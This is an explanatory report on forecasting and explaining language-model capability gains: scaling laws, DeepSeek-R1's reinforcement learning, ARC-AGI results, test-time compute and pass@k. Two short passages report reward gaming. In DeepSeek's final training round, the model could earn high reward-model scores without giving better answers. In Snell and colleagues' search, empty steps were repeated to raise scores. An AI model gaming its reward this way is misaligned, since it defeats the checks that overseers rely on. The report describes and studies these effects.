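*Hinted Scaling Laws* comes closest to forecasting far ahead from small models that appear unable to do the task. It predicted a GSM8K score to within three percentage points from models with a thousandth of the compute. The method needs worked solutions to the problems, which researchers use as hints. They can show a model the first part of a solution, show it the solution with some words blanked out, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token. The GSM8K forecast used the third kind of hint. Accuracy rises smoothly with the strength of the hint, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as more compute,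 so a single curve can describe both. Setting the hint strength to zero on that curve gives the forecast. An ordinary curve was 12 points too low, even when fitted to models with up to a tenth of the target's compute.

Hints can also prevent large forecasting errors. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on AIME, the school mathematics competition. The model scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by three points. Across several model families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

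The method needs a worked solution for every problem and works best with several training runs at each size. With only one run at most sizes, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits the evidence that luck strongly affects when a small model learns a skill.

### Cheaper forecasts and their limits

Forecasting loss can take very little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which trains in under an hour on one graphics processor. Such small models are extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

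The law still held for a model with 268 million parameters, which was about eight times the size of the largest one used to fit it and took about 60 times as much compute to train. For still larger models, small random errors in the measurements grow into large errors in the forecast.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues add that loss reliably indicates ability only if the training data stay the same. This may be why earlier researchers, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes, found models with nearly identical loss but quite different task scores. A developer can use loss to choose between model designs trained on the same text, but cannot safely use it to choose between collections of training text.

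In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how well a model with a given amount of pre-training could do after the best fine-tuning available. They collected scores for thousands of open models and, for each of six benchmarks, fitted a curve that 98% of the models fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute, the curve is at 83% for following instructions and 54% for the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

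Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to older models still held for models released in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two points of the 98% target. Averaged over all six, the curves missed the target by 2.2 points, which is only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. They also tested the curves only at levels of compute they had already observed, so the results provide little evidence about larger models.

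### How far ahead forecasts can reach

The published tests differ greatly in how much smaller the models behind a forecast were than the model it was about:

| Quantity | Lead in compute | How close the forecast came |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, OpenAI | 10,000 times | Very close, no figure published |
| Loss, Gadre and colleagues | 300 times | Within 0.7% |
| Pass rates on HumanEval problems that small models sometimes solve | 1,000 times | Very close on one group, worst on the easiest |
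| GSM8K score, with hints | 1,000 times | Within 3 percentage points |
| Average error rate on 17 tasks that small models can already do | 20 times | Usually within 4% of the true value |
| Error rate on one of those tasks, or one like them | 20 times | Off by up to 82% of the true value |
| Where scores first rise above chance | 2 to 4 times | Within 0.1 of the true loss |

Only OpenAI's forecasts in this table are for a model trained with more compute than GPT-3. The other forecasting methods could be more or less accurate at the scale of GPT-4.

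OpenAI probably could not have forecast the bar exam result the way it forecast HumanEval. A model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have had about a fifteenth as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI's models smaller than GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

GPT-3.5 would have been a better guide. If GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 by as much as GPT-3.5 had improved on GPT-3, it would have scored between 56% and 64%. The pass mark was roughly 60%, so GPT-4 would have been about equally likely to pass or fail. It actually scored 75.7%. Bommarito and Katz's prediction was more accurate, but they were forecasting a date rather than the effect of compute.

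Today's methods might have forecast GPT-4's bar exam result well enough. In published tests of forecasting with hints, the median error was 4.3 points, and a forecast that much too low for GPT-4's multiple-choice score would still have been a comfortable pass. However, those tests did not include a bar exam, and essays are harder to forecast because somebody has to mark them. Methods of this kind also cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

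Forecasting o1 and o3 would have been harder still, because these methods base their predictions on pre-training, and both models also had large amounts of reinforcement learning. Among the open models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the best competition mathematics score for a given amount of pre-training kept rising from one period to the next, so a curve fitted to older models would have underestimated the scores of newer ones.

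## Did scale cause the gains, or did new training methods?

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose nearly seventyfold. Scale was probably the main cause of the gains, although OpenAI also changed the training text and perhaps the model's design. From GPT-4 to o3, the biggest gains came from a new use of reinforcement learning, which taught models to benefit from long chains of thought. That method also works better with more compute, so scale contributed to these gains too.

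### GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of its exams twice, once after pre-training and once after the later stage of feedback from human raters. It reports average scores of 73.7% before the feedback stage and 74.0% after, and concludes that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. Some individual scores changed much more, with chemistry rising from 58% to 72% and calculus falling from 67% to 58%. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for essays, because a model fresh from pre-training is bad at following instructions, so the finding doesn't cover the written half of the bar exam.

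It also doesn't show that scale was responsible. Pre-training can improve because a developer uses more compute, better text or a better network design, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about any of these. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI did disclose that it had put some of GSM8K's practice problems into GPT-4's pre-training text, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain came from scale. Training data can matter a lot. Extra training on code turned a 12-billion-parameter model that solved none of the HumanEval problems into Codex, which solved 28.8%.

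The best evidence for scale is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which it made from small models trained with the same methods. Compute was the main thing that changed between the models, and loss fell as predicted over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. More compute clearly improves a model trained with GPT-4's methods. But GPT-3 was trained with different methods, and nobody has published a test of those methods with GPT-4's compute, so we can't say how much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from the change in methods.

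### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI gives few details of how it trains its o-series models to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full account of its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek gave a pre-trained model mathematics, programming and logic questions whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, which differed because it chose its tokens partly at random. A program rewarded each response for a correct final answer and for using the required format, regardless of how the model had reasoned.

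The next step compares each response with the other 15. If r_i is the reward for response i, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose that a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, leaving out the reward for format:

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | No signal |
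| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | No signal | – |

Training then makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in the others less probable, while limiting how much each update can change the model. A rare success has a strong effect, but if all 16 responses are wrong, the model learns nothing about how to answer that question. The method therefore depends on a pre-trained model that already succeeds occasionally.

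DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, and the model wrote more than five million responses in total. Its score on AIME, the school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

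The score and response length also jumped at step 8,200, just after DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Someone who saw only the scores might have taken the jump for a threshold in what the model had learned.

This first version, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then ran the reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Next, it trained the model further on selected responses and ordinary writing, and ran a last round of reinforcement learning that added rewards from other models that scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model could learn to earn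 high scores without giving better answers.

R1's training was cheap, at $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the model it started from, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 is less than a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for the reinforcement learning stage.

Older models could also write out their reasoning when asked, but Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 gained less and less from longer chains of thought. Reinforcement learning made the extra length more useful, so developers could get better results from test-time compute, whether or not the training gave the model any new underlying ability.

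### ARC-AGI and the jump to o3

The most dramatic gain of the second period came on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The AI researcher François Chollet published them in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has prepared for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. A hidden rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, and each has a different rule. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

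| System | Date of result | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low effort | April 2025 | 41% |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% |

In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, Chollet called the December result a qualitative shift and wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves one and runs it. Such a model can become good at any task with enough examples, but it can't combine its programs into a new one for an unfamiliar problem. In Chollet's view, o3 can, because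 it searches for a chain of thought that fits the puzzle, and that chain of thought is itself a program written in ordinary language.

The scores before o3 give him some support. The GPT series scored zero at first and still scored almost zero with nearly seventy times more compute. But on many tasks, scores stay flat for a long time before they rise, and an ARC answer counts only if every cell is right. As with exact match, this can make steady improvement look like a jump, although a wrong guess about the rule usually makes many cells wrong at once.

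The comparison with GPT-4o was also uneven. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on about 300 of the public practice puzzles, or 75% of them. This was legitimate, because the practice puzzles exist to teach the format and basic concepts, and the test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize had no version of the model without this training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released four months later was a different model, with less test-time compute, the ability to read images, and extra training for use as a chatbot. OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% and 53%, depending on how much reasoning the model used. With so many changes, the lower score can't be attributed to the missing practice puzzles alone. At 53%, the released model still solved about ten times as many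 puzzles as GPT-4o, which is hard to explain by pre-training if Epoch AI is right that reasoning training added little to the total compute. ARC Prize also found that typical reasoning systems with a single chain of thought levelled off at about 30%, well below the released o3's higher score.

Chollet's account of *how* o3 worked has held up less well. He guessed that a second model guided a search through possible chains of thought, and he wrote that the system depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. A month later, DeepSeek got similar behaviour from R1-Zero without a guiding model or labelled examples. Chollet also wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything", but OpenAI attributes o3's improvement over o1 to about ten times more training compute and ten times more reasoning at test time, and compares the trend to the one it saw in pre-training. OpenAI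 introduced a new method between GPT-4o and o1, then achieved much of o3's improvement by scaling that method up.

Even the high score with 1,024 samples came from a rather crude kind of scaling. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. It raised the score by 12 points and the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, according to ARC Prize's revised estimates, compared with about $5 for a person.

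Much smaller systems have since shown that size matters little on this test. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer, reached 45%. CompressARC starts with 76,000 random parameters, trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, and solves 20%. GPT-3, with 25,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model, solved none. These results support Chollet's view that a better method can beat a much larger model. They also make a high ARC score weaker evidence of general ability, since the Tiny Recursive Model can't hold a conversation or write a program.

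### What happened on the harder ARC tests

In early 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has more complex puzzles in the same format. The released version of o3 scored under 3% on it. ARC-AGI-3 followed with small games that have no instructions, so players have to explore to learn the rules and even the goal. Using fewer actions also raises the score.

| Model | Date of result | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
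|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

OpenAI's models went from less than 1% to a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in about four months, although Claude Opus 5, from a different company, falls in between. GPT-5.5's score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores from July onwards come from its *Results*.

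One explanation for the speed is that the games give little reward for partial understanding. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

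Some of that score came from the software around the model rather than from scale or training. ARC Prize tested the same model with two sets of supporting software. At the highest effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 98.6% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. Software from the company Poetiq made Google's Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers repeatedly, which raised that model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

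ARC Prize has also changed its view of reasoning models. Chollet and colleagues now argue that these models can reliably automate a task if their pre-training text covered the necessary knowledge and a program can check the answers. They write that the models' reasoning performance is still tied to that knowledge in a way that people's is not. If they are right, pre-training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and it makes little sense to credit o3's abilities to only one of the two.

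### How much pre-training is reasoning worth?

Researchers can still compare new training methods with scale by estimating the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have had to grow to produce the same score. Epoch AI estimated it for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. The curve reached o1's score at roughly nine times GPT-4o's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model without reasoning training would have needed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match o1.

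That is about as large as the increase in compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training. On these benchmarks, reasoning training may have been worth more than either the Transformer (the network design that all GPT models use) or mixture-of-experts designs, which save compute by using only part of the network for each token. Better methods can thus be worth as much as more than a year of growth in computing power. At the recent rate of about fourfold a year, training compute would take about 19 months to grow ninefold.

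Epoch AI stresses that the estimate is rough. The curve overstates the effect of compute because later GPT models also had better pre-training methods, so the true value of reasoning training may be higher than ninefold. GPT-4o's compute is another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI inferred its published figure from the model's benchmark scores, so if the calculation used that figure, both halves of the ratio depend on similar curves.

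A bigger problem is that o1 also writes much more before it answers, so the ninefold gain combines training with test-time compute. To separate them, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. On that assumption, training and extended thinking contributed about equally to a total gain of around tenfold, so each would account for a gain of about threefold.

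Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a different conclusion from Epoch AI's data on the same two models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares their scores at the same number of tokens and finds only a modest gain from training. Most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. The two analyses differ partly because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even without extended thinking, so Epoch AI counted some of the effect of longer answers as an effect of training. But the longer answers helped only because the model had learned to use them, so neither way of dividing the credit is obviously right.

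The pattern of gains is better evidence that reasoning training caused them. Reasoning models improved most on mathematics, where a program can check the answers during training. They gained almost nothing on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and little on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. More pre-training on general text would be unlikely to favour checkable problems so strongly.

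### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its AIME score. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that performance consistently improved with more reinforcement learning (RL) and with more time spent thinking. Ord noticed that the two lines have different slopes. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

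In general, multiplying test-time compute by T gives the same benefit as multiplying RL compute by

R = T²

so ten times more RL is worth about three times more thinking. OpenAI's later charts fit this rule. RL compute grew about 10,000-fold between the earliest version of o1 and the final o3, and the AIME score went from about 26% to 88%. And o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to get the same score, as the rule predicts for a model with a tenth of the RL compute.

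Ord then compares RL with pre-training. Earlier researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. By Ord's rule, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. By these estimates, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 helped only a little more than doubling pre-training compute would have. The thousandfold increase during o1's own training was equivalent to about ten times more pre-training compute, close to Epoch AI's estimate of nine. The agreement may be luck, since Epoch AI's figure also includes the effect of longer thinking.

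Despite these poor returns, RL was good value at first because it used so little compute. In Ord's example, a developer increases RL spending from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training. This raises total training costs by about 9%, whereas getting the same improvement from longer reasoning would triple the cost of every answer. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL spending multiplies the whole training budget by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. In November 2025, Ord concluded that RL might bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before it became too expensive.

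The evidence for the rule is thin. It comes mainly from one company's charts of results on one mathematics competition, and Ord had to measure the slopes from graphs, some of which had no numbers on the compute axis. GPT-5 also seemed to fit the rule, but only if it had ten times as much RL training as o3, which OpenAI has not confirmed. One source for the comparison with pre-training is a study of board games. Test-time compute also doesn't always help as much as the rule assumes. On ARC-AGI-1, 172 times more of it raised o3-preview's score by just 12 points, though the score was already high and the extra compute went to repeated attempts.

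A more basic objection is that the rule treats RL and longer thinking as alternatives, when RL made longer thinking useful. GPT-4 could not have gone from 20% to 80% on AIME by writing a hundred times as much. Ord agrees that making longer thinking useful may be RL's most important legacy. The rule also describes the returns to more compute with a fixed method, but methods improve. Epoch AI suggests that better data and algorithms, not compute, might account for most of the progress in reasoning models up to o3. It also points out that developers could run short of suitable problems for RL before they run short of compute.

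### GPT-4.5 and the models of 2026

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of scaling without reasoning training. It probably used more compute than the reasoning models of the time. Epoch AI found that it scored below o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and even the smaller o3-mini on AidanBench, which tests whether a model can keep producing creative answers to open questions. If scale alone were the best way forward, GPT-4.5 should have done particularly well on open-ended tasks like these, because they don't have simple answers for reinforcement learning to check.

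This result suggests that in early 2025, a developer with spare compute got more from reasoning training than from a bigger base model. OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion, since it built GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5 and put more effort into the later stages of training. However, the result comes from only one benchmark, and OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. It also doesn't show that the extra pre-training was useless, because that would require a comparison with GPT-4o.

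By 2026, developers were combining scale with new training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without saying how much each contributed. The quote comes from a product launch, but a company probably wouldn't keep paying for larger pre-training runs if they had stopped helping. The gains of 2026 also show that progress continued after cheap RL scaling was due to run out, but refuting Ord's rule would require figures for how much RL the new models had.

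ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closest to separating the effects of training from those of extra thinking. With software that preserved its reasoning between moves, the model scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 99.9% at its best setting. With the standard software, it scored 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". Longer thinking therefore made a large difference with the standard software but hardly any when reasoning was preserved. The model's performance at "none" came from its training, but that included both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and only OpenAI could test a version with just one of them.

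## Could a weaker model do the same work with more time?

Reasoning models succeed partly because they work longer on each question. If an older model could match them by working even longer, scale would only have made models faster.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed can replace quality. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a mind that thinks like a person but faster "weakly superhuman", and used "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human mind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a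 human mind and vastly smarter.

Nobody can run the experiment on a dog, but anyone can give a language model a thousand attempts at the same problem.

### What a thousand attempts are worth

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

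pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

With one attempt per problem, the models in the last two rows would both nearly always fail, so a test could hardly distinguish them. With a thousand attempts, one of them usually succeeds and the other almost never does.

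Taken literally, the formula favours the view that scale only adds speed, but a weaker model can need far too many attempts for this to hold in practice. A language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and every token has to be right. A model that gets each token right 97% of the time succeeds about once in 21 attempts, and one that gets each token right half the time succeeds about once in 10³⁰. Generating that many replies with a model of GPT-3's size would take about two billion billion times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

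So the useful question is whether a weaker model gets there in a number of attempts that someone could afford. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave small and older models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. (Their lead author is Bradley Brown, not the Tom Brown of the GPT-3 paper.) They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right:

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
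|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Real bug reports (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Competition maths for school pupils (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes up to 12 billion | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The first row is impressive because the best system at the time fixed 43% of those bugs with one attempt each. Extra attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

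Luck probably explains much of the result in the third row. The researchers checked only the final answer, and many answers to such problems are small whole numbers, so ten thousand guesses will match a lot of them. A program is much less likely to pass its tests by accident, and the Pythia models solved no programming contest problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. Ten thousand failures suggest that the chance of solving each problem in a single attempt was below about 1 in 3,000, but they don't prove that the ability is absent.

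In an older example, Codex solved slightly more HumanEval problems with 100 attempts at each than GPT-4 later did with one. On short functions with automated tests, repeated attempts could close much of the gap between the two models, though GPT-4 would also score higher with 100 attempts.

### Recognising the right answer

Generating a hundred programs to get one that works is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. Software tests can often identify a working program, and a proof checker can identify a valid formal proof. But the tests in SWE-bench Lite are part of the benchmark's answer key. A programmer fixing a new bug may have no test that shows whether the fix is right, so the 56% is higher than the same method would achieve in practice.

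Without a reliable way to check answers, most of the benefit of repeated attempts disappears. Brown and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of MATH problems in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. When they had to choose one answer per problem, their best method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. One method was to choose the most common answer. If the right answer appears in 3% of attempts and a particular wrong one in 20%, more attempts only make a wrong result more certain. Another method was to have a second model score every answer, which also stopped helping at around 100 attempts.

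A better checker might do more. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led the model to correct answers on easier problems, and the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. Correct answers therefore tend to come with correct reasoning, which a checker could look for.

Counting any correct attempt as a pass would make no sense on a multiple-choice exam, because four different guesses at a four-option question always include the right answer.

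The 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics shows how large a gap can come from choosing badly. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives these scores out of 600, in a year when a gold medal took about 360:

| System | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, submissions chosen by its designed strategy | 50 | 213 |
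| o1-ioi, no need to choose | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

With the 50 submissions that human contestants get, o1-ioi finished in the 49th percentile. It had written programs good enough for a gold medal but couldn't pick them out. When o1-ioi could submit 10,000 programs to the official judge, o3's lead over it fell from 183 points to 34.

o3's advantage may be larger than 34 points, since OpenAI gives no score for it with 10,000 submissions, and that score might have been far higher. But o3 also had more than one try. OpenAI had it write 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute.

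Checking each step can save far more work than checking only the final answer. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. Getting all ten right in a single attempt takes ten billion tries on average. If each step is checked before the model moves on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all.

### Exchanging training for thinking

Some researchers have measured how much extra compute a model needs when answering to make up for less compute in training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves and looked ahead through possible moves before each turn. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the look-ahead,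 until no look-ahead remained.

GPT-4 was trained with seventy times as much compute as GPT-3. If extra compute per answer could replace training compute at the same rate in language models, GPT-3 could have made up the difference by using about 150 times as much compute on each answer.

In Hex, too, strength seems to come mostly from having more tries. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, though this similarity may be a coincidence. Jones also expected that performance might show "spikes" where a program had achieved some key insight, but found none.

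Hex is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play out any line of moves to see who wins and needs to know only a few rules. Even in Hex, each program's strength levelled off as it looked further ahead.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether a smaller language model could make up for its size with more time. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 up to 256 attempts at each MATH problem. They trained one copy to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution, since the ordinary model did neither well. They compared the results with a single answer from a model about 14 times larger.

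A fair comparison has to include the cost of training, which the larger model pays once and then spreads over every answer it gives. Each token also takes about three times as much compute in training as in answering. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and both train on the same amount of text, total costs are equal when the smaller model spends

M + 3(M − 1) / R

times its usual compute on each answer. R is the number of tokens the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. For a lightly used model, with R at 0.16, the smaller model can spend about 260 times its usual compute per answer. For a heavily used one, with R at 22, it can spend only 16 times as much.

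On easy and medium questions, the small model with extra time generally beat the larger one when usage was light. On the hardest fifth, neither more attempts nor step-by-step search helped much, and the larger model was the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the small model was right in 2,048 attempts, so the hardest questions were the ones where its p was close to zero. The pass@k formula predicts that a few hundred attempts won't help much when p is that low, and the larger model started with a higher p.

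Extra time could even make answers worse. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones unless something else chose among the versions. More intensive search sometimes found solutions that earned high scores by repeating empty steps.

A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems when it used search and a separate model to score its steps. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models and found that none was best in every case, although the best result kept improving with more compute. Both papers tested reasoning, and Snell and colleagues chose MATH because they expected extra time to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge it needs.

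### Does reinforcement learning only save time?

The same test applies to the training behind o1 and o3. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

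Two imaginary problems show how the lead can change hands. The original model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero:

| Average over the two problems | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5% | 37% | 82% | 100% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

RL could plausibly reduce the share of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of batches of eight attempts will include a success. Yue and colleagues used batches of that size in their training runs. Training therefore usually gets no signal from that problem, while it keeps strengthening whatever works on easier ones. In one of those runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within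 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school maths questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programming tests showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, whereas training on a stronger model's worked solutions adds new ones.

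*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that RL only makes a model faster, at least for short training runs. It examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, longer training also produced a modest improvement in reasoning.

NVIDIA's ProRL team argued that most RL runs are too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. RL usually penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. NVIDIA periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one so that the model could keep changing. ProRL's supporters say that the trained model could solve some problems that the original could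 not solve even with many attempts.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes NVIDIA researchers, tested ProRL's models on about 3,400 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The later version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original did solve. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt fails a thousand attempts 37% of the time. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses.

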